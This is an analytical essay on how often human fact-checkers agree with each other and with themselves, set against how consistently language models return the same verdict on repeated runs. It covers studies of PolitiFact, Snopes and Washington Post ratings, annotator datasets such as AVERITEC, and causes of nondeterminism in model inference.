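The software compared the words in each outlet's one-sentence summaries of claims, giving more weight to rare words. For each Snopes claim, it picked the most similar PolitiFact claim and accepted the pair if their similarity was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues chose this method and threshold because they came closest to reproducing the hand-made labels from Lim's study. This produced 749 matching claims, or 6.4% of Snopes's output.

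Lee and colleagues counted PolitiFact's Pants on Fire rating as False, so that PolitiFact and Snopes each had five ratings from True to False. Snopes also has labels outside this scale, such as Satire, Scam and Miscaptioned. The two outlets gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 claims (69.6%). Merging True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, resolved only 35 of the 228 disagreements, which raised the number of matches to 556 (74.2%).

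They then read the 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

- In 98 pairs, Snopes had used one of its more specific labels.
- In 59 pairs, the outlets had focused on different aspects of the claim.
- In 57 pairs, the claims were similar but the key fact was different.
- In 13 pairs, Snopes had said Unproven and PolitiFact had said False at a different time.
- One pair was a real contradiction.

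The contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both outlets checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact argued that the word could include any American and rated the claim Mostly False. Lee and colleagues conclude from this count, one contradiction in 749, that the two outlets agree to a high degree.

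### Which differences can be explained away

Raising agreement from 69.6% to almost 100% takes four decisions, some more defensible than others. The table shows the result of applying them one after another to the counts from Lee and colleagues.

| Treatment of the differing pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Count all 228 as disagreements | 521 of 749 (69.6%) |
| Drop the 57 pairs with different key facts | 521 of 692 (75.3%) |
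| Also count the 98 pairs with more specific labels as agreement | 619 of 692 (89.5%) |
| Also drop the 13 pairs with different timing | 619 of 679 (91.2%) |
| Also count the 59 pairs with different focus as agreement | 678 of 679 (99.9%) |

Dropping the 57 is right. In one of them, Snopes gave a rating of True to the claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and PolitiFact gave a rating of False to the claim that only one person died that day, so the two verdicts support each other.

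The ratings in the 98 pairs differ mostly because Snopes and PolitiFact use different labels. Someone who sees Miscaptioned on one site and False on the other learns from both not to trust the post. Ideally, though, Lee and colleagues would have written down which Snopes labels correspond to which PolitiFact labels before they looked at the disagreements, because a conversion made afterwards can be chosen to explain away almost any of them.

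Two fact-checks of the same claim can appear to conflict only because they were published at different times. On April 9, 2021, Snopes gave a rating of Unproven to the claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated the claim False three days later. If better evidence had appeared in between, both verdicts were reasonable when published, so such pairs should be excluded from a measure of consistency rather than counted as agreement.

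One of the 59 differences in focus involved a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. Snopes rated it False, and PolitiFact rated almost the same claim Mostly False. The outlets agreed that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because a spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. Readers who see only the labels don't learn this reason. The outlets disagreed about whether a related fact makes a false statement partly true, which is the kind of question that a rating between True and False is supposed to answer.

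The two ratings in this example are close, so a weighted statistic would count it as a minor disagreement. But not all 59 pairs with different focus were this close. Merging the neighbouring labels removed only 35 disagreements in total, so at least 24 of the 59 still disagreed. The Carson case had a similar cause, since it also depended on how each outlet read the claim, but it differed in that the ratings fell on opposite sides of the scale.

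A tester has to measure agreement the same way for language models and human fact-checkers. If a model answers False on one run and Mostly False on the next because it considered office budgets only the second time, a tester who compares labels will record a change. The comparable human figure also comes from comparing labels, with the mismatched claims removed. It is about 75%, or about 90% if the tester also treats labels like Miscaptioned and False as equivalent. The 99.9% figure would be a fair comparison only if someone had also read the model's differing answers and excused the differences in the same way.

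Even the 75% agreement rate may be too high. Lee and colleagues hand-checked only the pairs that disagreed, according to *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* (2023), another of their appendices. When they tried their software on Lim's data, only 75% of the pairs it accepted were true matches. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatches, and they found 57 by hand. The other 130 would be among the 521 "agreements", where two unrelated false claims can easily both be labeled False. Removing them would bring agreement back down to about 70%. This estimate is rough because the software may have performed differently on Snopes's claims.

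### Agreement on degree and on the bottom line

The Washington Post tried to catalogue every false or misleading claim Donald Trump made during his first term as president, and ended with 30,573 entries. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched this database for 513 of his statements from that term that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower. Two of the researchers, working independently, looked for entries on the same topic that shared a phrase of about two to five words with the PolitiFact statement and were dated within three days of it. They found matches for 77.4% of the statements, a far larger overlap than in the other studies. Deciding what counted as a match took some judgement, and the two researchers' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797.

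For 109 statements rated by both the Washington Post and PolitiFact, the correlation between the Post's Pinocchios and PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter ratings was 0.45. Agreement was nearly perfect for Pants on Fire statements, but the Pinocchios for Half True statements looked almost random. Most disagreements were by one category, and only six were by two. In one of the largest, the Post gave Four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had received an award for donating land in New York State.

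The correlation would probably have been higher with a wider range of claims. The Post supplied only ratings of two to four Pinocchios, and the calculation did not include PolitiFact's True and Mostly True ratings, so easy agreements that a claim was true could not raise the correlation.

Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but here the study's design could hide disagreement. The Post's database included only statements the Post considered false or misleading, so a matched statement could not have come out as true. If the Post had checked one of PolitiFact's Half True statements and judged it accurate, the statement would have been missing from the database. Half True statements were missing 35% of the time, compared with about 20% for each of the lower ratings. The Post may have thought some of them accurate, or may never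 have checked them.

The test on statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True has the same weakness. Only one of the 64 appeared in the Post's database of falsehoods, but that doesn't mean the Post judged the other 63 true.

Better evidence comes from a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks. FactCheck.org had also checked 21 of the statements, and Snopes had checked eight of those 21. Markowitz and colleagues found no disagreement over whether any of them was true or false. But with only 21 statements, that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 13%. The four researchers also checked ten statements themselves without consulting published fact-checks. They all agreed on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false.

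Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, had reached a similar conclusion about campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012. Her results look so different from Lim's partly because she treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter she did this because the PolitiFact and Fact Checker scales corresponded so poorly. When she compared PolitiFact with FactCheck.org on ordered scales, the correlation was 0.66, according to Allen and colleagues. FactCheck.org publishes no ratings, so someone first had to convert its articles into scores.

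Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler raised a more basic objection in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), arguing that fact-checkers wrongly treat political facts as unambiguous. They criticized outlets for giving a single verdict to statements containing several facts, and for rating predictions about events that had not yet happened. Partly in response, Amazeen argued in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that different outlets reach consistent verdicts, which would be surprising if their methods were that arbitrary.

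Her reply answers part of the objection. If verdicts on political claims were mostly guesswork, separate outlets would often reach opposite verdicts, and they rarely do. But journalists who share conventions could also agree on one label for a statement that doesn't deserve a single label. The poor agreement on ratings near Half True gives Uscinski and Butler some support, since ambiguous statements tend to get those ratings.

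Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, found much less agreement than Amazeen when they compared fact-checks on disputed topics instead of individual advertisements. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, they looked at what PolitiFact, the Fact Checker and FactCheck.org had published on whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has and what effects the national debt will have. The outlets agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had covered racism.

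The two findings are compatible. Outlets can give the same verdict on the same advertisement and still leave different impressions of a topic, because they check different statements about it. The wider comparison may matter more to a citizen forming an opinion on the national debt, but it is unsuitable as a human baseline for a model that judges individual claims, because the outlets were not rating the same items.

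### Brazilian debates and larger collections

Matching claims across outlets is less uncertain for election debates, since every outlet hears the same words. *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023) compared five Brazilian outlets' verdicts on the 2022 presidential debates. According to *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), the study covered 600 checks, of which 142 overlapped, and 97 of those 142 agreed (68%). Lelo attributes the disagreements to conflicting methods and different interpretations of what the candidates meant.

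| Study | Outlets | Period | Overlap | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact, Washington Post | 2013–2016 | 77 | 64% |
| Lee and colleagues | PolitiFact, Snopes | 2016–2022 | 749 | 70% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact, Washington Post | Trump's first term | 109 with both ratings | Not reported (correlation 0.45) |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian outlets | 2022 | 142 | 68% |

The three percentages are surprisingly close, but the researchers describe them differently. Lelo calls 68% a "widespread lack of consistency", while Lee and colleagues start from 70% and conclude that agreement is high. The similarity of the percentages may be partly a coincidence, because the studies used different scales, claims and matching rules.

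Altuncu and colleagues made a much larger comparison possible with FACTors, a dataset of 118,112 English-language fact-checks published by 39 organizations from 1995 to 2025. Their software converts each claim into numbers that represent its meaning, then matches claims whose numbers are similar enough. Using a similarity threshold that gave 95% correct matches in a hand-labelled sample, it found 7,327 checks that overlapped with another organization's, covering 2,977 distinct claims. These are about 6% of all checks, close to the figure for Snopes and PolitiFact. The dataset omits The Washington Post because its paywall blocked the collection.

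Altuncu and colleagues suggest using the data to study consistency between fact-checkers, but they do not report how often the verdicts agree. Calculating agreement from the dataset's labels would be risky. The 39 organizations word their verdicts differently, so Altuncu and colleagues reduced them to six categories. They converted the most common short verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 checks, and trained a language model to label the rest. That model was right 84.9% of the time in testing.

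If two outlets reached the same verdict and the model labelled both articles with independent errors, both labels would be correct only 72% of the time (0.849²), and roughly a quarter of these agreements could show up as disagreements. The researchers corrected the model's least confident labels by hand, which would reduce the problem. Someone would still need to read the original verdicts for at least a sample of the 2,977 claims to produce a trustworthy figure.

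### Which claims get checked twice

All these studies depend on what outlets decide to publish, and outlets mostly publish checks of false claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) calculates that, of the claims in FACTors with a true, partly true, false or misleading verdict, 8% were rated True, or 11% counting Mostly True. The share is even lower in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which sorts 214,646 claims from ClaimReview, a format that outlets use to make their fact-checks readable by search engines. Of these, 4.3% were True, 19.4% were in between and 76.3% were False.

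Two outlets that assigned those three labels at random, in those proportions, would agree on 62% of claims (0.763² + 0.194² + 0.043²). The claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact checked may have had a different mix of labels, and Snopes rates more claims True or Mostly True than most outlets do (29% of its checks, compared with 11% at PolitiFact). Still, chance could account for much of the 74% agreement after merging, because that figure isn't corrected for it.

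The shortage of true verdicts also hides disagreements. If FactCheck.org drops a claim because it appears to be true and another outlet rates it False, only the False rating is published, and studies of published ratings cannot detect the conflict.

Claims that several outlets check are probably also easier to judge than average, which would raise agreement. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examines fact-checks of misleading narratives, which are broader than single claims. Only 22% of the narratives were checked by exactly one organization, and those that several organizations checked at once seemed to be the most prominent and the easiest to debunk.

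The verdicts are not independent either. PolitiFact's reporters routinely look for other outlets' findings, and their article about DMX cited the one Snopes had published three days earlier. The two verdicts differed in that case, but more often an earlier article probably leads later reporters to the same sources and conclusion. Earlier articles could also reduce agreement if editors prefer to publish when they have something new to add. FACTors records publication dates, so researchers could compare pairs published on the same day with pairs published weeks apart. Higher agreement among pairs published weeks apart would suggest copying, although better evidence could also have become available in the meantime.

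Treating an outlet as a single rater also hides variation among its writers. In the period Lee and colleagues studied, 177 people wrote for PolitiFact and 13 for Snopes. A difference between the two outlets' ratings could come from their house rules or from the individual writers, and published ratings rarely show which. To separate the two, researchers need several fact-checkers to rate the same claims without seeing one another's answers.

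## Human raters judging the same claims under controlled conditions

Allen and colleagues avoided the selection problem of published fact-checks by giving the same 207 news articles to three professional fact-checkers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site. The articles came from Facebook, whose software had favoured posts that were widely shared, concerned civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false. Each fact-checker read every article, researched its central claim online and labelled it True, Misleading, False or Not sure.

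### Panels of professionals

The first 20 articles were a trial. The fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers gave them feedback and discussed any large differences. The fact-checkers then judged the other 187 articles without contact with one another.

All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, exactly two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. A two-to-one split contains one matching pair out of three, so a random pair of fact-checkers agreed on about 63% of articles. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. Published ratings from different outlets match 64% to 70% of the time before adjustment, so the panel did no better, even though it had only four labels to choose from.

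Allen and colleagues report that the discussions in the trial brought out "real, reasoned disagreements, rather than misunderstandings or sloppiness", so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason the fact-checkers disagreed. But each fact-checker also had to decide what an article's central claim was, so two people could check different sentences, reach different verdicts and both be right. Agreement would probably have been higher if the researchers had written out the claim.

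The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven scales, such as how accurate, reliable and unbiased it was, and the researchers averaged these into one score. The average correlation between pairs of fact-checkers was 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. There were only three pairs, and their correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so an average of 0.62 means the remaining pair was also at about 0.53. Two of the fact-checkers therefore agreed closely with each other, while the third agreed less with either of them. A different third fact-checker could have changed the result considerably.

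In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had four journalists rate 368 articles, including nearly all of those from Allen's study. The journalists had just completed a selective mid-career fellowship. They rated each article from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading), and had to search for evidence and link to the best they found. The average correlation between two journalists' ratings was 0.65.

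One of the four said there was not enough information to judge 54 of the articles, while the others almost never said so. Resnick and colleagues left these missing ratings out of the correlations. Studies that compare labels usually count "can't tell" as a different verdict from True or False, so the same behaviour would have lowered agreement in such a study.

On the articles from Allen's study, the average rating of the four journalists correlated at 0.81 with the average rating of the three fact-checkers. Averages agree better than individuals because personal quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters whose scores correlate at r with one another:

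reliability of the average = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The reliability of the panel's average rating is 0.83 for the three fact-checkers and 0.89 for the four journalists, whose individual ratings correlated at 0.67 on these articles. The highest correlation to expect between the two averages is therefore √(0.83 × 0.89), or 0.86. The observed 0.81 is close to that limit, even though one panel scored accuracy and the other misleadingness. As groups, the two panels judged these articles in nearly the same way, and most of the disagreement came from differences between individual raters.

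Two other studies tested professionals on news so recent that fact-checking outlets had seldom covered it. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) collected verdicts on 135 popular stories from low-quality sites within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two of the same researchers, explains that the fact-checkers had 48 hours and used only internet research, without calling original sources as a newsroom might. An individual fact-checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. This is a more lenient measure than the pairwise agreement used for the 63% figure from Allen's panel.

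For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Aslett and colleagues hired six fact-checkers from national media organizations at $10 per article, and later replaced them with another six. Five fact-checkers rated most articles, judging each one as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, which the researchers call "quite low".

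A higher kappa in Aslett's study would not have been surprising, because its scale merged False with Misleading and so could not record disagreement between the two, and its articles included mainstream news as well as stories from dubious sites. But Aslett's fact-checkers had to judge articles within a day or two of publication, which may have cancelled these advantages. Sanderson and Tucker note that many of the articles in Allen's study were months or years old, so other people had already established whether they were true.

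| Study | Professional raters | Articles | Research | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | 3 freelance fact-checkers | 207 | Own online research | Fleiss' kappa 0.38, correlation 0.62 |
| Resnick and colleagues | 4 journalists | 368 | Own online search, with a link | Correlation 0.65 |
| Godel and colleagues | Fact-checkers from major news outlets | 135 | Online research within 48 hours | 72.8% match with the others' most common verdict |
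| Aslett and colleagues | Usually 5 fact-checkers per article | 155 in the first phase, more later | Verdict within 24 hours | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |

These four results are not fully independent. Resnick's articles came from Allen's and Godel's collections, and Godel's articles seem to overlap with Aslett's, since both teams picked the most popular story of the day from the same kinds of sites during the same winter. The evidence therefore rests mainly on two pools of American news articles from around 2020.

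Low agreement also affects research that uses fact-checkers' verdicts as an answer key. Aslett's main finding was that people who search online about a false story become more likely to believe it. The researchers repeated the analysis using only false stories whose majority verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. The effect kept its direction, but on the true-or-false measure it lost statistical significance in two of four studies. A model's measured accuracy could also shift if the answer key includes claims that a slightly different panel would have labelled differently.

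### One rater compared with a panel

A model's agreement with humans depends on how many humans stand behind the verdict it has to match. Resnick and colleagues show how large this effect is. They always used a single journalist as the target and varied who was trying to predict that journalist's ratings:

| Predictor | Correlation with one other journalist |
|---|---|
| One layperson who searched for evidence | 0.52 |
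| One journalist | 0.65 |
| Average of two journalists | 0.70 |
| Average of three journalists | 0.73 |
| Average of 18 laypeople who searched for evidence | 0.74 |

The 18 laypeople were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. Their individual ratings were much noisier than the journalists', but their average predicted a journalist's rating slightly better than three other journalists did. A model that reached 0.70 on this test would therefore beat a second journalist, but this wouldn't demonstrate professional skill, because a big enough group of amateurs can do the same. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) found a similar pattern for truthfulness ratings. Individual workers agreed little with one another, but their combined answers correlated well with those of expert fact-checkers.

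The average of three fact-checkers' ratings is easier to match than one fact-checker's ratings. Allen and colleagues reported that 22 laypeople, shown only a headline, an opening sentence and the publisher's web domain, agreed with the fact-checkers more than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The laypeople's average correlated at 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers, compared with 0.62 between one fact-checker and another. If the three fact-checkers' scores were equally spread out, 0.66 against their average corresponds to about 0.57 against a single fact-checker, which is below 0.62. The laypeople did very well for people who had done no research, but they did not outperform a professional.

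Researchers can easily make the same mistake with a language model by measuring its agreement with a panel's majority verdict and comparing that figure with the agreement between two individual fact-checkers. The fair alternative is to hold out one fact-checker at a time and score both the model and the remaining fact-checkers against that person's verdicts.

### Annotators of claim-verification datasets

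Researchers who build automated fact-checkers need thousands of claims with verdicts, and they often pay annotators to supply them. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had covered. The annotators worked for Appen, a data-labelling company, and were not trained journalists. They could label a claim supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label, which resembles Half True, covers claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

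One annotator extracted each claim from the published fact-check and added any missing context, such as the country and year behind "we have 21 million unemployed". A second annotator broke the journalist's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages dated before the claim, and gave a verdict. A third saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave their own verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again.

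To measure agreement, a second set of annotators redid the questions, answers and verdicts for 100 claims. The researchers report a free-marginal kappa of 0.619, which assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels, here 25%. That implies raw agreement of about 71% (0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75). Fleiss' kappa for the same verdicts was only 0.503, because most claims in the dataset are refuted, which raises chance agreement. The 0.503 is the figure to compare with the 0.38 and 0.42 from the professional panels.

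Appen's annotators had an easier task in two ways than a fact-checker or model that starts with only the claim, so their agreement doesn't show that they are more consistent than professional fact-checkers. First, both sets of annotators started from the same published article, and the documents it linked to were their preferred sources. They could not cite the article as evidence and were free to reject its verdict, but they had read a journalist's explanation of what was wrong with the claim. Second, the 100 claims came from the finished dataset, after the researchers had discarded those on which annotators repeatedly disagreed.

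### Why supplied evidence and purpose-written claims raise agreement

Judging a claim from scratch involves deciding what it means, finding evidence, choosing which evidence to trust, and picking a label. Two people can differ at any of these steps. Giving them the same evidence reduces the chances of this.

Resnick and colleagues tested the effect by randomly assigning their Mechanical Turk workers to three conditions. One group only read the article. Another also had to search for evidence. The third looked at up to four links that the searchers had found, chosen to include those most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. The table uses the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar people's ratings of the same article are, compared with the differences between articles.

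| Condition | Agreement among individual workers (intraclass correlation) | Correlation between liberal and conservative averages |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Own search | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Shared links | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The comparison between the no-research and shared-links conditions is the most trustworthy because both lost about the same share of recruits. Many more recruits failed to qualify for the condition that required a search, so those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

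Shared links improved agreement more than they improved the verdicts. About 15 workers who had searched for themselves predicted a journalist's rating as well as three other journalists could, but even 54 workers with shared links did not. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led workers to make the same errors, which averaging cannot remove. A language model that receives the same retrieved pages on every run could likewise give more consistent verdicts while repeating the errors in those pages.

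Raters can also disagree when they are given evidence. In the AVERITEC dataset, the annotator who saw only the prepared questions and answers often disagreed with the person who had written them. Between 24% and 28% of the claims kept, depending on the part of the dataset, had needed a second attempt. The discarded claims were those on which the annotators still disagreed after two attempts.

Claims written for a test avoid much of this trouble. FEVER, a widely used dataset, contains statements derived from Wikipedia, and its false claims are altered versions of existing sentences. If the source gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and the test claim gives 1952, any careful reader who has the page will mark the claim as refuted, because the claim's writer made sure the page would settle it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also class SciFact, which draws on scientific papers, as synthetic. They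 list Climate-FEVER, which uses real claims from the web, among the datasets whose evidence may be insufficient for a verdict.

Real claims rarely come with a sentence that contradicts them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. One annotator might search for vaccinated sharks, find nothing, and reasonably answer "not enough evidence". Another might discover that the claim rests on vaccine makers' use of a chemical extracted from sharks, and check that instead. High agreement on FEVER-style claims is therefore a poor human baseline for a model that judges political statements or rumours.

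### Whether people repeat their own verdicts

None of the panels can separate disagreement caused by stable differences in judgement between two fact-checkers from disagreement caused by each one's own inconsistency. Separating them requires repeated ratings by the same people, which are rare even outside fact-checking. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

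They then ran their own experiment with crowd workers on four language tasks, none of which involved judging whether claims were true. For each task they picked 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly. Sixteen workers labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Agreement between workers | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 68.3% | 74.4% |
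| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The third task, textual entailment, is the closest to fact-checking because workers decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Different workers disagreed with each other 41.4% of the time, and a worker disagreed with their own earlier answer 27.4% of the time, about two-thirds as often. Across all four tasks, workers disagreed with themselves about three-quarters as often as they disagreed with each other. Much of the disagreement between workers may therefore come from individual workers answering inconsistently.

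If the same ratios held for Allen's fact-checkers, who disagreed on about 37% of articles, each would repeat their own verdict roughly 72% to 76% of the time. This is a rough guess, because the workers judged items chosen for being contentious, and some may not have been paying attention. A professional who has spent half an hour on research and written down the reasons is probably more consistent.

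*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) describes an experiment in which crowd workers judged statements about COVID-19. The researchers repeated the task several times, with both new and returning workers, and found that time had a major effect on the quality of the judgements. This finding doesn't show whether individual workers would repeat their verdicts, because the quality of a group's verdicts can change even if every worker would, and can stay the same even if many individual verdicts change.

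Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, assessed a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles against criteria for good practice and found that PolitiFact generally did well. Their largest complaint was that in 279 cases, about a third of the sample, PolitiFact gave a single rating to a statement that contained several claims. Such ratings are a likely source of inconsistency, since an editor who finds half of a statement true and half false must decide how much each half counts, and might decide differently another day. The study does not measure whether that happens.

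None of these studies had professional fact-checkers judge the same claims again without seeing their first verdicts. Without that baseline, nobody can say whether a model that changes its verdict on 10% of claims is more or less consistent than a professional.

Testing fact-checkers twice would be harder than running a model twice, because people may remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators' agreement with themselves fell as the time between sessions grew. Fact-checkers would probably need months to forget a claim they had researched, and the available evidence could change in that time. Researchers could give them the same saved documents both times, which would test only how consistently they interpret evidence, or let them search again, which would add differences in what they found. The model would have to work under the same conditions.

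## The same claim put to the same model repeatedly

Testers measure a language model's self-consistency by sending it the same prompt several times and counting how often the verdict changes. A few researchers have done this with factual claims, but more have done it with models that judge other material, such as chatbot answers or reports by AI agents.

### Why identical input can give different verdicts

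The most familiar cause is random sampling. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score_j / T)

Software divides a model's token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a model is about to write its verdict, True and False are the only options, and False scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model writes False 73% of the time. At 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. Dividing by zero is impossible, so at a temperature of zero the software takes the token with the highest score. Lowering the temperature improves consistency much less when the scores are nearly tied. If False leads by only 0.01, the model writes it 50.2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 52.5% at 0.1.

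A temperature of zero often doesn't produce the same text every time, though in theory it should. This is because a model's scores come from a huge number of additions, and computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a more extreme example, in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

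The same additions in the same order always give the same total, so rounding alone can't explain the variation. But companies that run models process many users' requests together in batches, and the software chooses the order of addition partly by batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines post as calling changes in batch size the primary reason that nearly all such services give varying output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request lands in.

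The differences are tiny, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) they change a token only when the top two scores are close. But this can happen at many points in a long answer, and one changed word can change the rest of the argument. In a test by Thinking Machines, summarized in slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

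*LLM-42* (2026) measured a substantial slowdown from that repair and suggests that this may be why companies mostly reserve repeatable computation for debugging. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes a faster method that holds the batch size fixed, but notes that current systems for running models do not give reproducible results.

The other two causes lie outside the model's calculation, so changing the temperature doesn't affect them. A model that searches the web may receive different pages the second time, and a company may replace the model it offers under the same product name without telling users.

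| Cause of variation | Does a temperature of zero remove it? | What does remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of tokens | Yes | Temperature zero, or a fixed seed for the random draws |
| Rounding differences between batches | No | Software that adds in the same order every time |
| Changed search results | No | Giving the model saved copies of the pages |
| A new version of the model | No | Requesting a fixed version, for as long as the company offers it |

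Sometimes testers cannot control even the first cause. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, set the temperature to zero for most of the language models they tested, but GPT-5.6 Luna accepted only a temperature of 1.

Temperature zero can also hide a model's uncertainty. A model that gives False only a slightly higher probability than True will answer False nearly every time. If the model reasons before answering, choosing the most likely word at each step may not produce the verdict it would reach most often over many sampled runs.

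### Repeated checks of false health claims

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) reports the most detailed repeated-run experiment on fact-checking. The experiment used 84 health claims that each cite a real study and misrepresent it. Experts at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had reviewed all of them, and the expected verdict was always Incorrect. The models could answer Correct, Incorrect or Not Enough Information.

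Each model judged every claim three times in each of four setups. The prompt was either short or gave detailed fact-checking instructions, and the evidence was either selected passages from the cited study or its full text. In a further test, the models had no evidence and relied on what they had learned in training. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1 and supplied any evidence themselves, so changing search results could not affect the verdicts. The table gives the share of claims on which all three runs agreed.

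| Model | No evidence | Passages, short prompt | Passages, detailed prompt | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 77% | 95% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 80% | 87% | 81% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 95% | 98% | 88% | 100% |

These figures count only claims that got the same verdict in every run, which is a stricter measure than the pairwise agreement researchers report for human fact-checkers. If all the other claims split two to one, GPT-5's lowest figure of 71% corresponds to pairwise agreement of 81%. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowd workers repeated 74% of their labels after two weeks, but they were not checking facts, so their lower figure doesn't show that GPT-5 is more consistent than a person.

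The sample is also small, at 84 claims, so the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5's 71% runs from about 61% to 80%. Ghafoor and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few points. A more informative result is that the detailed prompt raised consistency in all six comparisons. It also changed the verdicts. With the full study as evidence, GPT-5 labelled 33% of the claims Incorrect under the short prompt and 75% under the detailed one, a much larger change than rerunning the same prompt produced.

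Every claim in this experiment was false, so a model that labelled a claim Correct on every run was consistent but wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 was perfectly consistent with the full study and the detailed prompt, but it labelled only 45% of the claims Incorrect. It labelled another 39% Correct on all three runs, so repeating the question would not have revealed those errors.

Without evidence, Qwen3-32B was also perfectly consistent, and it labelled 82% of the claims Incorrect, more than in any test with evidence. It may have learned from its training data that these claims were false, since Health Feedback's reviews are public, or it may tend to reject surprising health claims. Testing it on true claims would help to separate these explanations, because a model with that tendency would reject many of them too. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on their set by favouring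 Incorrect without engaging with the evidence.

The one-sided set also complicates comparisons between prompts. For GPT-5 with the full study, the detailed prompt raised unanimity from 71% to 73%, but it also made Incorrect the dominant label, so more of the matches could have happened by chance. If all the splits were two to one, Fleiss' kappa fell from about 0.70 to 0.55. Adding true claims to the set would reduce this prevalence problem for any model that can recognize them as true.

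A second fact-checking experiment, reported in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), used a much higher temperature of 1. It put 500 claims to a model such as GPT-4o-mini five times each and allowed only two verdicts, Support and Refute. The model gave its verdict a probability close to 1 on claims that the researchers classed as known to it, while the probabilities on unknown claims were much more spread out. The model repeated its verdict mainly on claims where it gave one label a high probability.

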